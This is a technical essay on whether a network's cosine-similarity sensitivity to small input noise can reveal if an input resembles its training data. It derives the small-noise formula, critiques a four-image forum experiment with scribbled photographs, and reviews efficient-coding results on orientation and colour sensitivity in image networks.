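# Cosine-similarity sensitivity as a signal of in-distribution inputs in neural networks

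## The question and how sensitivity is measured

A neural network passes an input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The *representation* of an input is its list of activations at a chosen layer. ResNet-50, a common image recogniser, takes in a photograph as 150,528 pixel values and has 2,048 activations at the layer before its output layer. A slight change to the photograph shifts these activations, a lot for some photographs and very little for others. The size of the shift may depend partly on what the network was trained on. Given only a trained network and one input, can we use the network's sensitivity to small changes in that input to tell whether its training data included similar inputs?

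A post on the forum LessWrong states the question in its title, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*. Many methods for detecting unusual inputs compare a new input with stored training examples, but people outside the company that built a network often can't get those examples. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, list the usual reasons: medical and personal records are private, some datasets are too large to share, companies keep theirs from competitors, and sometimes the data are lost. Their example is a diagnostic system that receives erroneous data, where a warning to the operator would be more useful than a positive or negative answer. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, point out that the same need arises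 with language models, because people routinely build on models that somebody else trained on unpublished text.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is *in-distribution*, or familiar, if the process that produced the training data could also have produced it. It is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different distribution. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a new photograph of a cat is familiar and an airplane is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the airplane as an example of a "semantic shift", where the input belongs to a class missing from the training data. A cartoon of a cat is also unfamiliar to this network. This is a "covariate shift", where the look changes but the right label is still "cat".

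Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the training set, and a mistake about that can spoil an experiment. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) audits a detector that switches off small components of a network and records how the representation shifts. The paper corrects a benchmark that wrongly labeled a class from the training data as unfamiliar, and it reports a negative overall result for the detector.

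### Scores, their direction and AUROC

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The *score direction* is the choice of whether high or low scores mean "unfamiliar". If two photographs score 0.002 and 0.005, the direction determines which one the detector rates as more likely to be unfamiliar. Begon and Geurts follow the common convention that high scores mean "unfamiliar", which would pick the second photograph.

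Detection performance is usually measured by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms at every threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that AUROC is also the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.2 and 0.4, the unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Common detectors that need no retraining reach only 0.54 to 0.59 on image collections close to their training data, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026).

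An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The score may still separate them well, as Howard (2026) explains in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, and a detector with an AUROC of 0 becomes perfect when its sign is flipped. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), a score based on the assumption that generated images respond more to noise than photographs do got 0.41 on images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Flipping the sign would bring that above 0.5, but knowing to flip it requires labelled examples of both kinds. Someone who has only the network's weights has no such examples and must get the direction from theory or from experience with other networks.

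Choosing a threshold raises a similar difficulty. *RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024), which detects AI-generated images using cosine similarity under noise, typically sets its threshold so that about 95% of real images pass, which requires a set of real images. A sensitivity score can rank inputs without data, but a yes-or-no decision needs some other basis for choosing the threshold.

Li and colleagues raise a deeper objection to such detectors. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each representation lay from those of the training images got an AUROC of 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. Distance in representation space measures how unusual a representation is, and an input from an entirely different distribution can have an ordinary one. The same objection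 applies to sensitivity, which measures how steeply a function changes at one point. A link between that steepness and the training data is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

### The small-noise formula

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular. It depends only on the angle, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) shows by writing the dot product as the product of the two lengths and the cosine. *Cosine sensitivity* is one minus the cosine similarity between the representations of an input and of a slightly perturbed copy.

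The perturbation is usually Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses a σ of 1/255 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1, equal to one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Its network is DINOv2, an image encoder (a network that turns images into representations) trained without labels.

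For small noise, cosine sensitivity follows from the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each input. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two activations. If the first activation rises by 1 per unit of the first input and the second by 2 per unit of the second input, with no other effects, then J is diagonal with entries 1 and 2. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) starts from the expansion in which a small input perturbation δ moves the output by Jδ, plus negligible terms of order δ².

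Let h be the representation of the clean input, so that the noisy copy lands near h + Jδ. Split the change Jδ into a part along h and a part at right angles to it. The part along h lengthens or shortens the vector without turning it, so cosine similarity ignores it. The matrix P = I − hhᵀ/‖h‖² removes that part and leaves PJδ. A sideways step of length ‖PJδ‖ at the tip of a vector of length ‖h‖ turns the vector by an angle θ of about ‖PJδ‖/‖h‖ radians, and for small angles 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2. Hence

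1 − cos θ ≈ ‖PJδ‖² / (2‖h‖²).

It remains to average over the noise. Each entry of PJδ is a sum of noise values with weights from one row of PJ. When one squares such a sum, the products of two different noise values average to zero because the values are independent, and each squared noise value averages to σ². Adding up the rows gives σ² times the sum of all squared entries of PJ, written ‖PJ‖² (the squared Frobenius norm). So

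mean cosine sensitivity ≈ σ²‖PJ‖² / (2‖h‖²).

*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses the same averaging step for networks that predict how a scene will develop. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) proves that this step requires only that the noise have equal variance in every input and no correlation between inputs. Uniform noise of the same variance would therefore work as well as Gaussian noise, but noise confined to the finest detail of an image would weight some columns of the Jacobian more than others.

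For example, let h = (3, 4), with length 5, let J be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and let σ = 0.1. The squared entries of J sum to 5. P removes the 2.92 that comes from changes along h, which leaves ‖PJ‖² = 2.08. The mean cosine sensitivity is 0.01 × 2.08 / (2 × 25), or about 0.0004, which corresponds to a turn of roughly 1.7 degrees. If h doubles to (6, 8) and J stays the same, ‖PJ‖² is still 2.08 because the direction of h has not changed. But ‖h‖² rises from 25 to 100, so the sensitivity falls to a quarter of its earlier value, about 0.0001.

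Each factor can change the result independently. Doubling the noise quadruples the sensitivity. A larger ‖PJ‖² means that the layer converts more of the noise into a change in direction, and most arguments about training and familiarity concern this factor. A larger ‖h‖ lowers the sensitivity, since the same sideways step turns a longer vector less.

That last factor can confound comparisons, because some networks give familiar inputs longer representations. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) trained image networks without labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found clearly shorter representations for images from the related set CIFAR-100. The same pattern appeared when they swapped the two sets. If an unfamiliar image has a representation 20% shorter and nothing else differs, the formula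 makes its cosine sensitivity 56% higher. An image's contrast and the choice of coordinates for the representation can also change the result, so comparisons need controls.

The absolute size of the number also means little. Hoffman and colleagues trained a recogniser of handwritten digits with and without a penalty on the Jacobian. The penalty barely changed test accuracy (99.0% with it, 98.9% without) but reduced ‖J‖ from 32.9 to 1.1. Two networks that are almost equally accurate on the same task can therefore differ thirtyfold in how strongly they respond. Sensitivity is best compared between inputs, with the network, layer and σ held fixed.

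### How small the noise has to be

The formula holds in the limit of small noise, and for image networks the noise must be surprisingly small. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) moved images along random directions and recorded where the response of seven trained encoders differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%. The median image reached that point at 0.05 gray levels for the encoder with the shortest linear range and at 0.31 for the one with the longest. Rounding an image to the 256 brightness steps of an ordinary file already introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. Beyond the linear range, the representation at first moves farther than the Jacobian predicts, then less far than predicted starting somewhere between 4 and 20 gray levels.

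Training strongly affects this. The output of a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, followed the linear prediction from its Jacobian for input changes of up to 13.2 gray levels with random weights, but only up to 0.12 after training.

Zhou and Wang's measurements show how large the formula's error is at practical noise levels. Their mean cosine similarities for 800 photographs in DINOv2 give a sensitivity of 0.0048 at σ = 0.01 (about 2.6 gray levels). At σ = 0.05, the formula predicts 25 times that sensitivity, or 0.12, but the measured value is 0.054. At σ = 0.3, it predicts 4.3, which is impossible because one minus a cosine cannot exceed 2, and the measured value is 0.61. Sensitivity to visible noise therefore depends on how the network behaves across a neighbourhood of the input, and the Jacobian at the input predicts it poorly. Results at different noise levels may differ even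 for the same network and images.

### Measures that resemble cosine sensitivity

Several of the experiments on this question measure something close to cosine sensitivity but different from it, and the differences can decide the outcome.

The plain Jacobian norm, ‖J‖², leaves out both P and the division by ‖h‖². In the example above, it is 5 for both the short and the long h, while cosine sensitivity falls to a quarter. Conversely, if a layer doubles all its activations, h and J both double, so ‖J‖² quadruples while cosine sensitivity does not change. Jelenić and colleagues use this norm in their detector, BLOOD, but compute it between one layer and the next, so it measures how a layer responds to small changes in its own input rather than in the pixels or words.

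A loss gradient measures sensitivity in a different quantity, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is and which training reduces. The gradient is the set of rates at which the loss changes with the weights or activations. Begon and Geurts argue that a well-trained network should have a small loss gradient on most inputs from its training distribution, so the gradient's size may indicate whether an input is familiar. The LessWrong post objects that gradient methods need labels, the loss function and the whole model, while cosine similarity works on any vectors from the middle of a network. Gradient methods don't always need labels, since one baseline in the comparison by Jelenić and colleagues treats the network's most likely answer as the true one. They do still need the loss function and the whole model, which matters for networks whose loss function hasn't been published.

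A third kind of measurement replaces random noise with a perturbation chosen for its large effect. The detector ODIN shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient of the network's confidence, and then measures the new confidence. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the Jacobian predicts a movement 130 to 220 times as long along the single most sensitive direction as along a random one. Random and chosen perturbations can also rank inputs differently. Suppose the Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 3 and 0 at one input and 2.5 and 2.5 at another. Random noise moves the representation more at the second input, where the squared entries sum to 12.5 rather than 9, but a perturbation in the most sensitive direction moves it more at the first.

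ODIN's step is also too large for the linear theory behind it. At 0.357 gray levels, the step exceeded the linear range along its own direction for every image in two of the four networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, and for at least 93% of images in the other two. Confidence nearly always changed in the direction the gradient predicted, but typically by only a third to two thirds of the predicted amount.

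### Two opposite predictions

The LessWrong post predicts that a small change to an input turns the network's representation of it more when the input is familiar. Networks discard some differences between inputs. For example, the ReLU, a common building block, maps every negative number to zero, so differences among negative values vanish. A network that has to tell trucks from lizards keeps the differences that matter for that task and gives the others less "real-estate" in its representations. Regions of input space far from the training data should then end up "pinched", with many different inputs landing on nearly the same representation, so a small change there should hardly turn the representation. On this argument, a large turn marks a region that training has spread out, and so a familiar input.

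Jelenić and colleagues expect networks to be less sensitive on familiar inputs. They argue that a network learns to transform data like its training data smoothly from layer to layer, so that nearby inputs stay close together. Training mostly leaves the layers as sharp as they were away from that data, and on harder tasks it can make them sharper there. On this account, a large response indicates an input outside the smoothed region. They measure ‖J‖² between layers, so their prediction applies to cosine sensitivity only if the projection P and the length of h do not cancel the effect.

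In both accounts, training reshapes the network mainly around its training data, but they differ on whether it stretches that region or flattens it. If cosine sensitivity is the score and higher values are taken to indicate unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC should be below 0.5 under stretching and above 0.5 under flattening.

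## A forum experiment with photographs and scribbled-on photographs

In *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, the LessWrong user dkirmani (2023) tested the stretching prediction on four images. Some were plain photographs, and the rest were photographs with scribbles added in GIMP, an image editor. As predicted, a small nudge lowered the cosine similarity more for the plain photographs than for the scribbled ones.

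The post went up on 5 August 2023 and takes about a minute to read. It links to code for repeating the experiment. Most of the reasoning is in the comments, where dkirmani answered objections.

### The procedure

The code runs an image through a trained network and records the activations at the third-last convolutional stage. A convolutional stage slides small filters across the picture, so its activations show which patterns occur and where. The code then changes the image slightly, runs it through again and computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. The further the similarity falls below 1, the more familiar the image is supposed to be.

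This is very cheap. It takes two runs of the network per image, with no training data, no labels and no gradients.

dkirmani wrote in the comments that the choice of the third-last stage "doesn't matter" and that vectors from anywhere in the middle of the model would do. Results from related methods give some reason to doubt this. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) looked for unfamiliar objects with networks that locate and label the things in a picture. They found that convolutions that add their input back to their output and also rescale their activations were consistently useful. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits and found that its loss gradients separated digits from other images more clearly in some parts of the network than in others. Neither team measured cosine sensitivity, so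 dkirmani could still be right. But if the layer does matter, anyone who tries several layers and reports only the best one will make the method look better than it is.

### Pinched and expanded regions

One commenter was confused about why the method works. The reply started from the idea that abstraction means throwing information away, with the ReLU as the simplest case.

In a layer with two ReLU units, one for each of two input numbers, the input (2, 1) produces the activations (2, 1). Raising the second input number by 0.1 changes the activations to (2, 1.1), which rotates the activation vector by about 2.2 degrees. The input (2, −1) produces (2, 0), and raising its second number by 0.1 leaves the activations unchanged. In dkirmani's terms, (2, −1) lies in a "pinched" region of input space and (2, 1) in an "expanded" one.

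Training adjusts the network's weights, so it influences which inputs fall in pinched regions. dkirmani expects these inputs to be mostly unfamiliar, so a large drop in similarity is supposed to mark a familiar input.

The argument is weakest in its claim about where the pinching happens. A network plausibly discards information its task doesn't require, but that is a claim about kinds of difference, such as shape or colour, and dkirmani needs a claim about regions of input space. A truck's paint colour doesn't affect whether it is a truck, so a good classifier could discard paint colour even for familiar trucks. By the same reasoning, the classifier should be most sensitive where trucks and lizards are hard to tell apart, and few familiar images are that confusing. Training didn't push the network to keep the differences between unfamiliar images, but it didn't push the network to remove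 them either.

A more charitable version of the argument is that the units of a trained layer detect features such as wheels and scales, and an unfamiliar image may contain few of them. Most units would then stay at zero even after a small perturbation, so the representation would hardly change direction. This could well happen in some networks, but it depends on how strongly unfamiliar images activate the learned features, and we can't determine that from the general idea of abstraction.

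Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of pinching. It is unaffected by changes that only lengthen the representation, so a region can appear pinched by this measure even when the network preserves plenty of information about it.

### How little four images can settle

The same commenter also objected that a network could be more sensitive to changes in some parts of its training distribution than in others. For example, its sensitivity may differ greatly between a photograph of a clear sky and one of a crowd, even if both are familiar. In reply, dkirmani gave the pinching argument, which concerns the difference between familiar and unfamiliar regions, not how much sensitivity varies among familiar images.

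That variation limits how good a detector can be. Suppose the sensitivities of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, with the familiar curve centred higher, as dkirmani predicts. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, a detector that treats low sensitivity as unfamiliar gets an AUROC of 0.92. If the centres are half a standard deviation apart, it gets 0.64, and most of its alarms will be hard to trust. The commenter thought the gap between the first two pictures looked small, but the gap has to be compared with the usual spread among photographs, and four images are too few to estimate that spread.

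Four images are also too few to rule out luck. If two are plain, two are scribbled on, and the score has nothing to do with familiarity, then the top two places in the ranking are equally likely to go to any of the six possible pairs of images. The two plain photographs would therefore come out on top, as predicted, one time in six. If the experimenter would have accepted a perfect separation in either direction and explained it afterwards, the chance rises to one in three.

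If each scribbled image is instead a copy of one of the plain photographs, comparing each photograph with its own copy is better because it removes the variation between subjects. But with two such pairs, a meaningless score would rank both pairs correctly by chance one time in four.

Even a few more images would make the test much more informative. With five of each kind, a meaningless score would rank all the plain photographs above the scribbled-on ones only once in 252 times. A realistic detector makes some mistakes, though, so it is more useful to know how much the AUROC varies by chance. For a meaningless score, the AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for two images of each kind and 0.04 for a hundred of each. The method is so fast that even a hundred of each would take little time, and dkirmani invited readers to run the code on their own pictures or on a live webcam.

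### What a scribble changes

Testing more images would not help if scribbles lower sensitivity for some reason other than being unfamiliar. When asked whether the drawn-on pictures were meant to be out of distribution, dkirmani said yes, because the training set contained photographs but none that someone had scribbled on in GIMP. This is a reasonable guess about most image networks, but large collections of web images contain photographs with captions, arrows and watermarks.

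A scribbled photograph is also only partly unfamiliar. A red line drawn across a picture of a truck leaves most of the truck visible. According to *In or Out?* (2023), the usual tests of image classifiers assume that an unfamiliar image contains no familiar class, even in the background. The scribble test breaks that assumption. It also changes an image's appearance, whereas many standard tests introduce a new kind of object. This difference isn't a flaw in itself, but success on scribbles would be weak evidence that the method can detect an animal absent from the network's training data.

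dkirmani defended the choice by pointing out that Lee and AlRegib also test their method on corrupted images. On small photographs with added noise, blur, snow or haze, Lee and AlRegib got an AUROC above 0.997 for every corruption at every severity. But they had first trained a detector on clean and corrupted images, so it could learn whatever traces each corruption leaves in the gradients. A score with no such training may fail badly. On a set of traffic signs with the mildest noise, Lee and AlRegib's detector got 0.50, no better than chance, and an older method based on distances between representations got 0.25, which means it mostly ranked the noisy signs as *more* familiar than the clean ones. At the strongest noise level, the two got 0.95 and 0.83. So an altered photograph won't necessarily score as unfamiliar, and whether it scores as more or less familiar than unaltered ones can depend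 on how strong the alteration is.

Scribbles also change the picture in ways that could affect cosine sensitivity directly. A stroke from an image editor is perfectly flat colour. Many filters in an image network respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, and a flat stroke has none. If a filter's ReLU outputs zero below some minimum contrast, slight noise on the stroke won't be enough to activate it. The same would happen with a photograph of a blank wall, even though blank walls are familiar.

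The stroke's edges are sharper than most edges in a photograph and can produce large activations, which make the representation longer. Under the small-noise formula, a representation that is 10% longer has about 17% lower cosine sensitivity if nothing else changes. Pure black or white strokes may also weaken the noise. A black pixel can't get any darker, so if a program adds Gaussian noise and then clips the result to the valid range, the clipping halves the noise's average squared size at that pixel.

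All three effects would make scribbled photographs look pinched in the way dkirmani predicts, even if the training data played no role. It is unclear whether the effects are large enough to matter. A photograph of real graffiti on a smooth wall would be an informative comparison, because it has broad areas of flat paint and fairly sharp edges but comes straight from a camera. If it scored as low as the GIMP scribbles, flat colour and edges would be the more likely explanation.

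Even a clear result for scribbles might not hold for other changes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examines skin-lesion classifiers given pictures with ink marks that were absent from their training data, roughly the medical equivalent of scribbles. According to the paper, detectors that do well on one kind of mark often fail on others.

### The older methods

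Another commenter replied that research on the subject already existed and linked a reading list and a lecture. dkirmani read the six papers on the list and found that none answered the question in the title. Most require a dataset. One of these, Outlier Exposure, trains the detector on a separate collection of unusual examples. Another fits bell-shaped distributions to the representations of each training class and measures how far a new input lies from them. The two remaining papers use the classifier's confidence, either its highest probability or the raw score behind it, and dkirmani dismissed them as showing only that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

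The complaint about datasets is fair, but the post dismisses the confidence methods too quickly. They use only the network and the input, so for a classifier they meet the condition in the post's title. They don't work on other networks, but for classifiers they are the obvious standard of comparison, and cosine sensitivity would have to do better than they do, or add something to them, to be worth using. Begon and Geurts had already taken up the same question in 2021.

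A commenter, leogao, thought the method sounded closely related to gradient-based detection and linked Lee and AlRegib's paper. In response, dkirmani objected that such methods need labels, the loss function and the whole model.

dkirmani was right about the loss function but mistaken about the labels. Lee and AlRegib replace the unknown correct label with an artificial one that marks every class as present, then measure how large a change to the weights this label would produce. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), a later paper from the same group, states that such labels remove the need for correct ones. A stronger objection would have been that Lee and AlRegib train their final detector on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which someone with only the weights doesn't have.

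The last alternative in the thread was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. One trains it on the original training set and treats an image as unfamiliar if the rebuilt version differs a lot from the input. dkirmani agreed that this could work, but noted that cosine similarity is fast and should apply to any part of a model. The autoencoder also needs the training set, and having access to that set makes the problem easier.

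The post's approach may extend beyond images. In one reply, dkirmani mentions that a user called @voooooogel replicated the method in language models. As with the images, the strength of this evidence depends on how many texts were compared and whether the unfamiliar ones differed from the rest in anything besides familiarity.

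## Image recognisers that are more sensitive to common features

According to the forum post, the network has discarded information in regions of input space where its representation barely changes. Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, makes the related but more careful prediction that a system with limited capacity should be most sensitive to changes in the stimuli that occur most often. Trained image recognisers show this pattern for simple features such as orientation and colour, but it is much less clear whether it extends to whole photographs.

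### When squeezing loses information

A function loses no information if it is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs share an output, however shallow its slope. For example, if part of a network computes y = x/1000, the output changes very little when x changes, but multiplying the exact value of y by 1,000 recovers x.

Researchers measure information loss with *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Mutual information stays the same when a smooth one-to-one function stretches or squeezes either variable, a property that *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) relies on. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains how this affects noiseless networks whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh. The mutual information between a continuous input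 and a hidden layer is infinite both before and after training, because arbitrarily small differences between activations still carry details of the input.

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to y, however, the inputs 1 and 2 become practically impossible to tell apart, because their outputs differ by only 0.001. Limited precision has a similar effect, since a computer that rounds y to two decimal places stores 0 for every x between −5 and 5. A function also loses information when it gives distinct inputs the same output, as a ReLU does when it outputs zero for both −1 and −2. A layer of ReLUs may still lose nothing, because one unit can output x when x is positive and another can output −x when x is negative.

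Real networks seem to merge inputs less than one might expect. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computed the mutual information exactly by coarsely rounding the activations. ReLU hidden layers showed no compression during training, and complex networks with many units per layer lost no information even at low precision. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that a standard language model with smooth activation functions gives every prompt a different final representation, with probability one over its random starting weights. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same representation. Distinct representations can still lie very close together, so sensitivity may vary a lot between inputs, but a small response isn't by itself evidence of lost information.

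A large response is also not evidence that a network has kept information. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine et al., 2026) compares two response curves that are equally steep at every point. One rises all the way, and the other rises to a peak and then falls. The second gives the same response to two different stimuli, one on each side of the peak, so it carries less information even though small changes are just as easy to detect.

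### Why common stimuli should get steeper slopes

Efficient coding goes back to 1961, when the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses use limited resources economically. Neurons are noisy and consume energy, so a brain can't represent every stimulus precisely and does best to represent the common ones more precisely. This would explain why people notice a slight tilt more easily in a vertical or horizontal line than in a diagonal one, since vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in everyday scenes.

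*Fisher information* measures this precision. Let f(x) be a neuron's average response to a stimulus x, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise in the response. If x changes by a small amount d, the average response changes by f′(x)d, where f′(x) is the slope. The change is detectable once it is about as large as the noise, so the smallest detectable change in x is about s/f′(x). For Gaussian noise with the same strength at every stimulus, the Fisher information is f′(x)²/s², which is one over the square of that smallest change. With a slope of 2 and s = 0.1, the smallest detectable change is 0.05 and the Fisher information is 400. This noise arises inside the system, whereas a test of cosine sensitivity adds noise to the input of a network that has no internal noise.

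Suppose the response can only rise from 0 to 1, and the noise is small and constant. The mutual information between stimulus and response equals the entropy of the response, a measure of how unpredictable it is, minus the entropy of the noise. Since the noise entropy is fixed, the curve that carries the most information is the one that makes the response as unpredictable as possible, which it does by using every response level equally often.

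Let p(x) be the probability density of the stimulus. A short interval of width dx contains a fraction p(x)dx of all stimuli, and the curve gives it a stretch f′(x)dx of the response range. Every response level gets equal use only if these two amounts match everywhere, so

f′(x) = p(x).

The best slope at each stimulus value is therefore proportional to how common that value is. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) cites an equivalent result for single neurons, in which the best response follows the cumulative distribution of the stimuli.

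For example, let x run from 0 to 1, with 80% of stimuli spread evenly over the lower half and 20% over the upper half. The density is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the lower half and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the upper half, so the best slopes are also 1.6 and 0.4. Stimuli in the lower half produce responses from 0 to 0.8. If s = 0.01, the smallest detectable change is about 0.006 in the lower half and 0.025 in the upper half. This curve carries 0.28 bits more per stimulus than a straight line of slope 1. Its slope is four times as steep in the lower half as in the upper half, so the Fisher information, which depends on the squared slope, is sixteen times as large there.

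The best relationship between Fisher information and p(x) depends on the goal. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2018) derives it for a population with a fixed number of neurons and a fixed total firing rate. If the population is to carry the most information, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of p(x), as for the single neuron. If it is to minimise the average squared discrimination error, Fisher information should be proportional to the square root of p(x). A fourfold difference in frequency therefore produces a sixteenfold difference in Fisher information under the first goal and a twofold difference under the second, but classifiers aren't trained for either goal.

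The information-based version fits animal data well. Ganguli and Simoncelli compared it in 2016 with data on orientation, spatial frequency, speed and two attributes of sound. Where suitable recordings existed, it explained 40% to 69% of the variance in how narrowly neurons respond. The error-based version fitted the data much less well.

### Orientation and colour in trained networks

The argument from limited capacity doesn't obviously apply to a trained image recogniser, because its units usually have no noise and its inner layers can have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, nevertheless found the pattern that efficient coding predicts. They studied three networks trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories): the convolutional networks VGG16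 and ResNet18, and a Vision Transformer, which works mostly without convolution.

To test orientation, the researchers used Gabor patches, which are patches of blurred stripes that fade out towards the edges. At each layer they computed how fast each activation changed as the stripes turned, then squared these rates and added them up:

D(θ) = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²,

where θ is the angle of the stripes and yᵢ is the activation of unit i. This equals the Fisher information that the layer would have if every unit had independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. They averaged D over ten positions of the light and dark bands.

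All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. It was absent from networks with random weights and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained networks' weights. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet with every photograph rotated by 45 degrees were more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals than the originals, but part of the old pattern remained. The researchers attribute the remainder to architecture, because they found that pooling activations over overlapping squares of a rectangular grid favours horizontal and vertical by itself.

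Colour is a cleaner test, since the grid should have little effect on hue. The researchers showed ResNet18 images of a single uniform colour, varied the hue, and averaged the results over saturation and brightness. The network was generally more sensitive to hues that occur more often among the strongly coloured pixels of ImageNet. When the researchers shifted every hue in the training photographs by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and trained a new network, the pattern of sensitivity shifted correspondingly. This is strong evidence that the training data caused the pattern. Readers will find it harder to tell how close the match is, because the paper shows only curves, without a correlation coefficient or other measure of fit, and each curve comes from a single network.

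*Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) had already tested the effect of rotation by training twelve copies of VGG-16, four each on photographs rotated by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees. A round mask kept the edges of the frame from adding horizontals and verticals. The peaks in Fisher information moved with the training set, but they did not fall exactly on the most common orientations. In the deep layers of a standard VGG-16, Fisher information peaked about 5 degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal and dipped in between, because many units responded most strongly at exactly vertical or horizontal, where their response curves were flat.

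A network that maximised information would have its highest Fisher information at the most common orientations. Henderson and Serences suggest that VGG-16 is better suited to detecting these orientations than to measuring them precisely. The dip complicates the use of sensitivity as a sign of familiarity, because the most common value of the feature gets a smaller response than its neighbours.

### Why gradient descent learns common features first

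Benjamin and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which networks learn features. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. They analysed *linear networks*, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, and trained them to reproduce photographs. Such a network can reproduce them perfectly if its matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which copies every pixel. It has no noise or shortage of units that would force it to represent some features better than others.

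Photographs vary along *principal components*, uncorrelated patterns of pixels ranked by how much they vary from image to image. The first are broad areas of light and dark, and later ones contain finer detail. Let aᵢ be the strength with which the network passes on component i, so that its sensitivity to that component is aᵢ², and let λᵢ measure how much the component varies. If the weights start out small and aligned with the components, then in a network with N layers

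daᵢ/dt = N λᵢ aᵢ^(2 − 2/N) (1 − aᵢ).

The last factor shrinks to zero as aᵢ approaches its perfect value of 1, and the network learns more variable components faster because of the factor λᵢ. For a one-layer network with aᵢ starting at zero, the solution is aᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢt). If two components have λ = 4 and λ = 1, their strengths at t = 0.25 are 0.63 and 0.22, so the sensitivities differ by a factor of about 8. At t = 2, the strengths are nearly 1 and 0.86, and the factor has fallen to 1.3, on its way to 1 with unlimited training.

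On this account, common features get higher sensitivity because training stops before the network has learned the rare ones equally well. Henderson and Serences's results fit this, since the bias towards common orientations was generally strongest early in training and then declined. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, point out that the pattern flattens when a reconstruction network without a bottleneck trains to completion. Their own encoder must compress each image into five numbers, and its Fisher information still peaks at the most common orientations after training. Limited capacity may therefore preserve a pattern that the order of learning produces only temporarily.

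For networks that learn from labels, the target value for a component depends on how useful it is for the task, rather than always being the perfect value of 1. Of two components with equal targets, the network learns the more variable one first, and it never learns a component that is irrelevant to the labels. To separate frequency from usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network to classify the angle of striped images, with the most common angle three times as frequent as the rarest. They deleted more of the labels for common angles so that each angle supplied the same total information across the dataset. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

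The proof covers only linear networks, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear ones may learn differently. The proof also uses "common" in a special sense, because how fast a network learns a feature depends on how much that feature varies across the training images. A feature present in a fraction q of images has variance q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.5. A feature in 99% of the training images has the same variance as one in 1% of them, so the proof gives no reason to expect extra sensitivity to a feature that nearly all familiar images share.

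### From single features to whole images

None of these orientation and colour experiments compared familiar images with unfamiliar ones. ImageNet consists of photographs, so a lone patch of stripes and a frame filled with one colour are both unfamiliar inputs. ResNet18 responded more strongly to changes around common hues even though all the test images were unfamiliar. An animal missing from the training data may also have common colours and many vertical edges. If sensitivity depended only on such features, a detector based on sensitivity would classify the animal as familiar.

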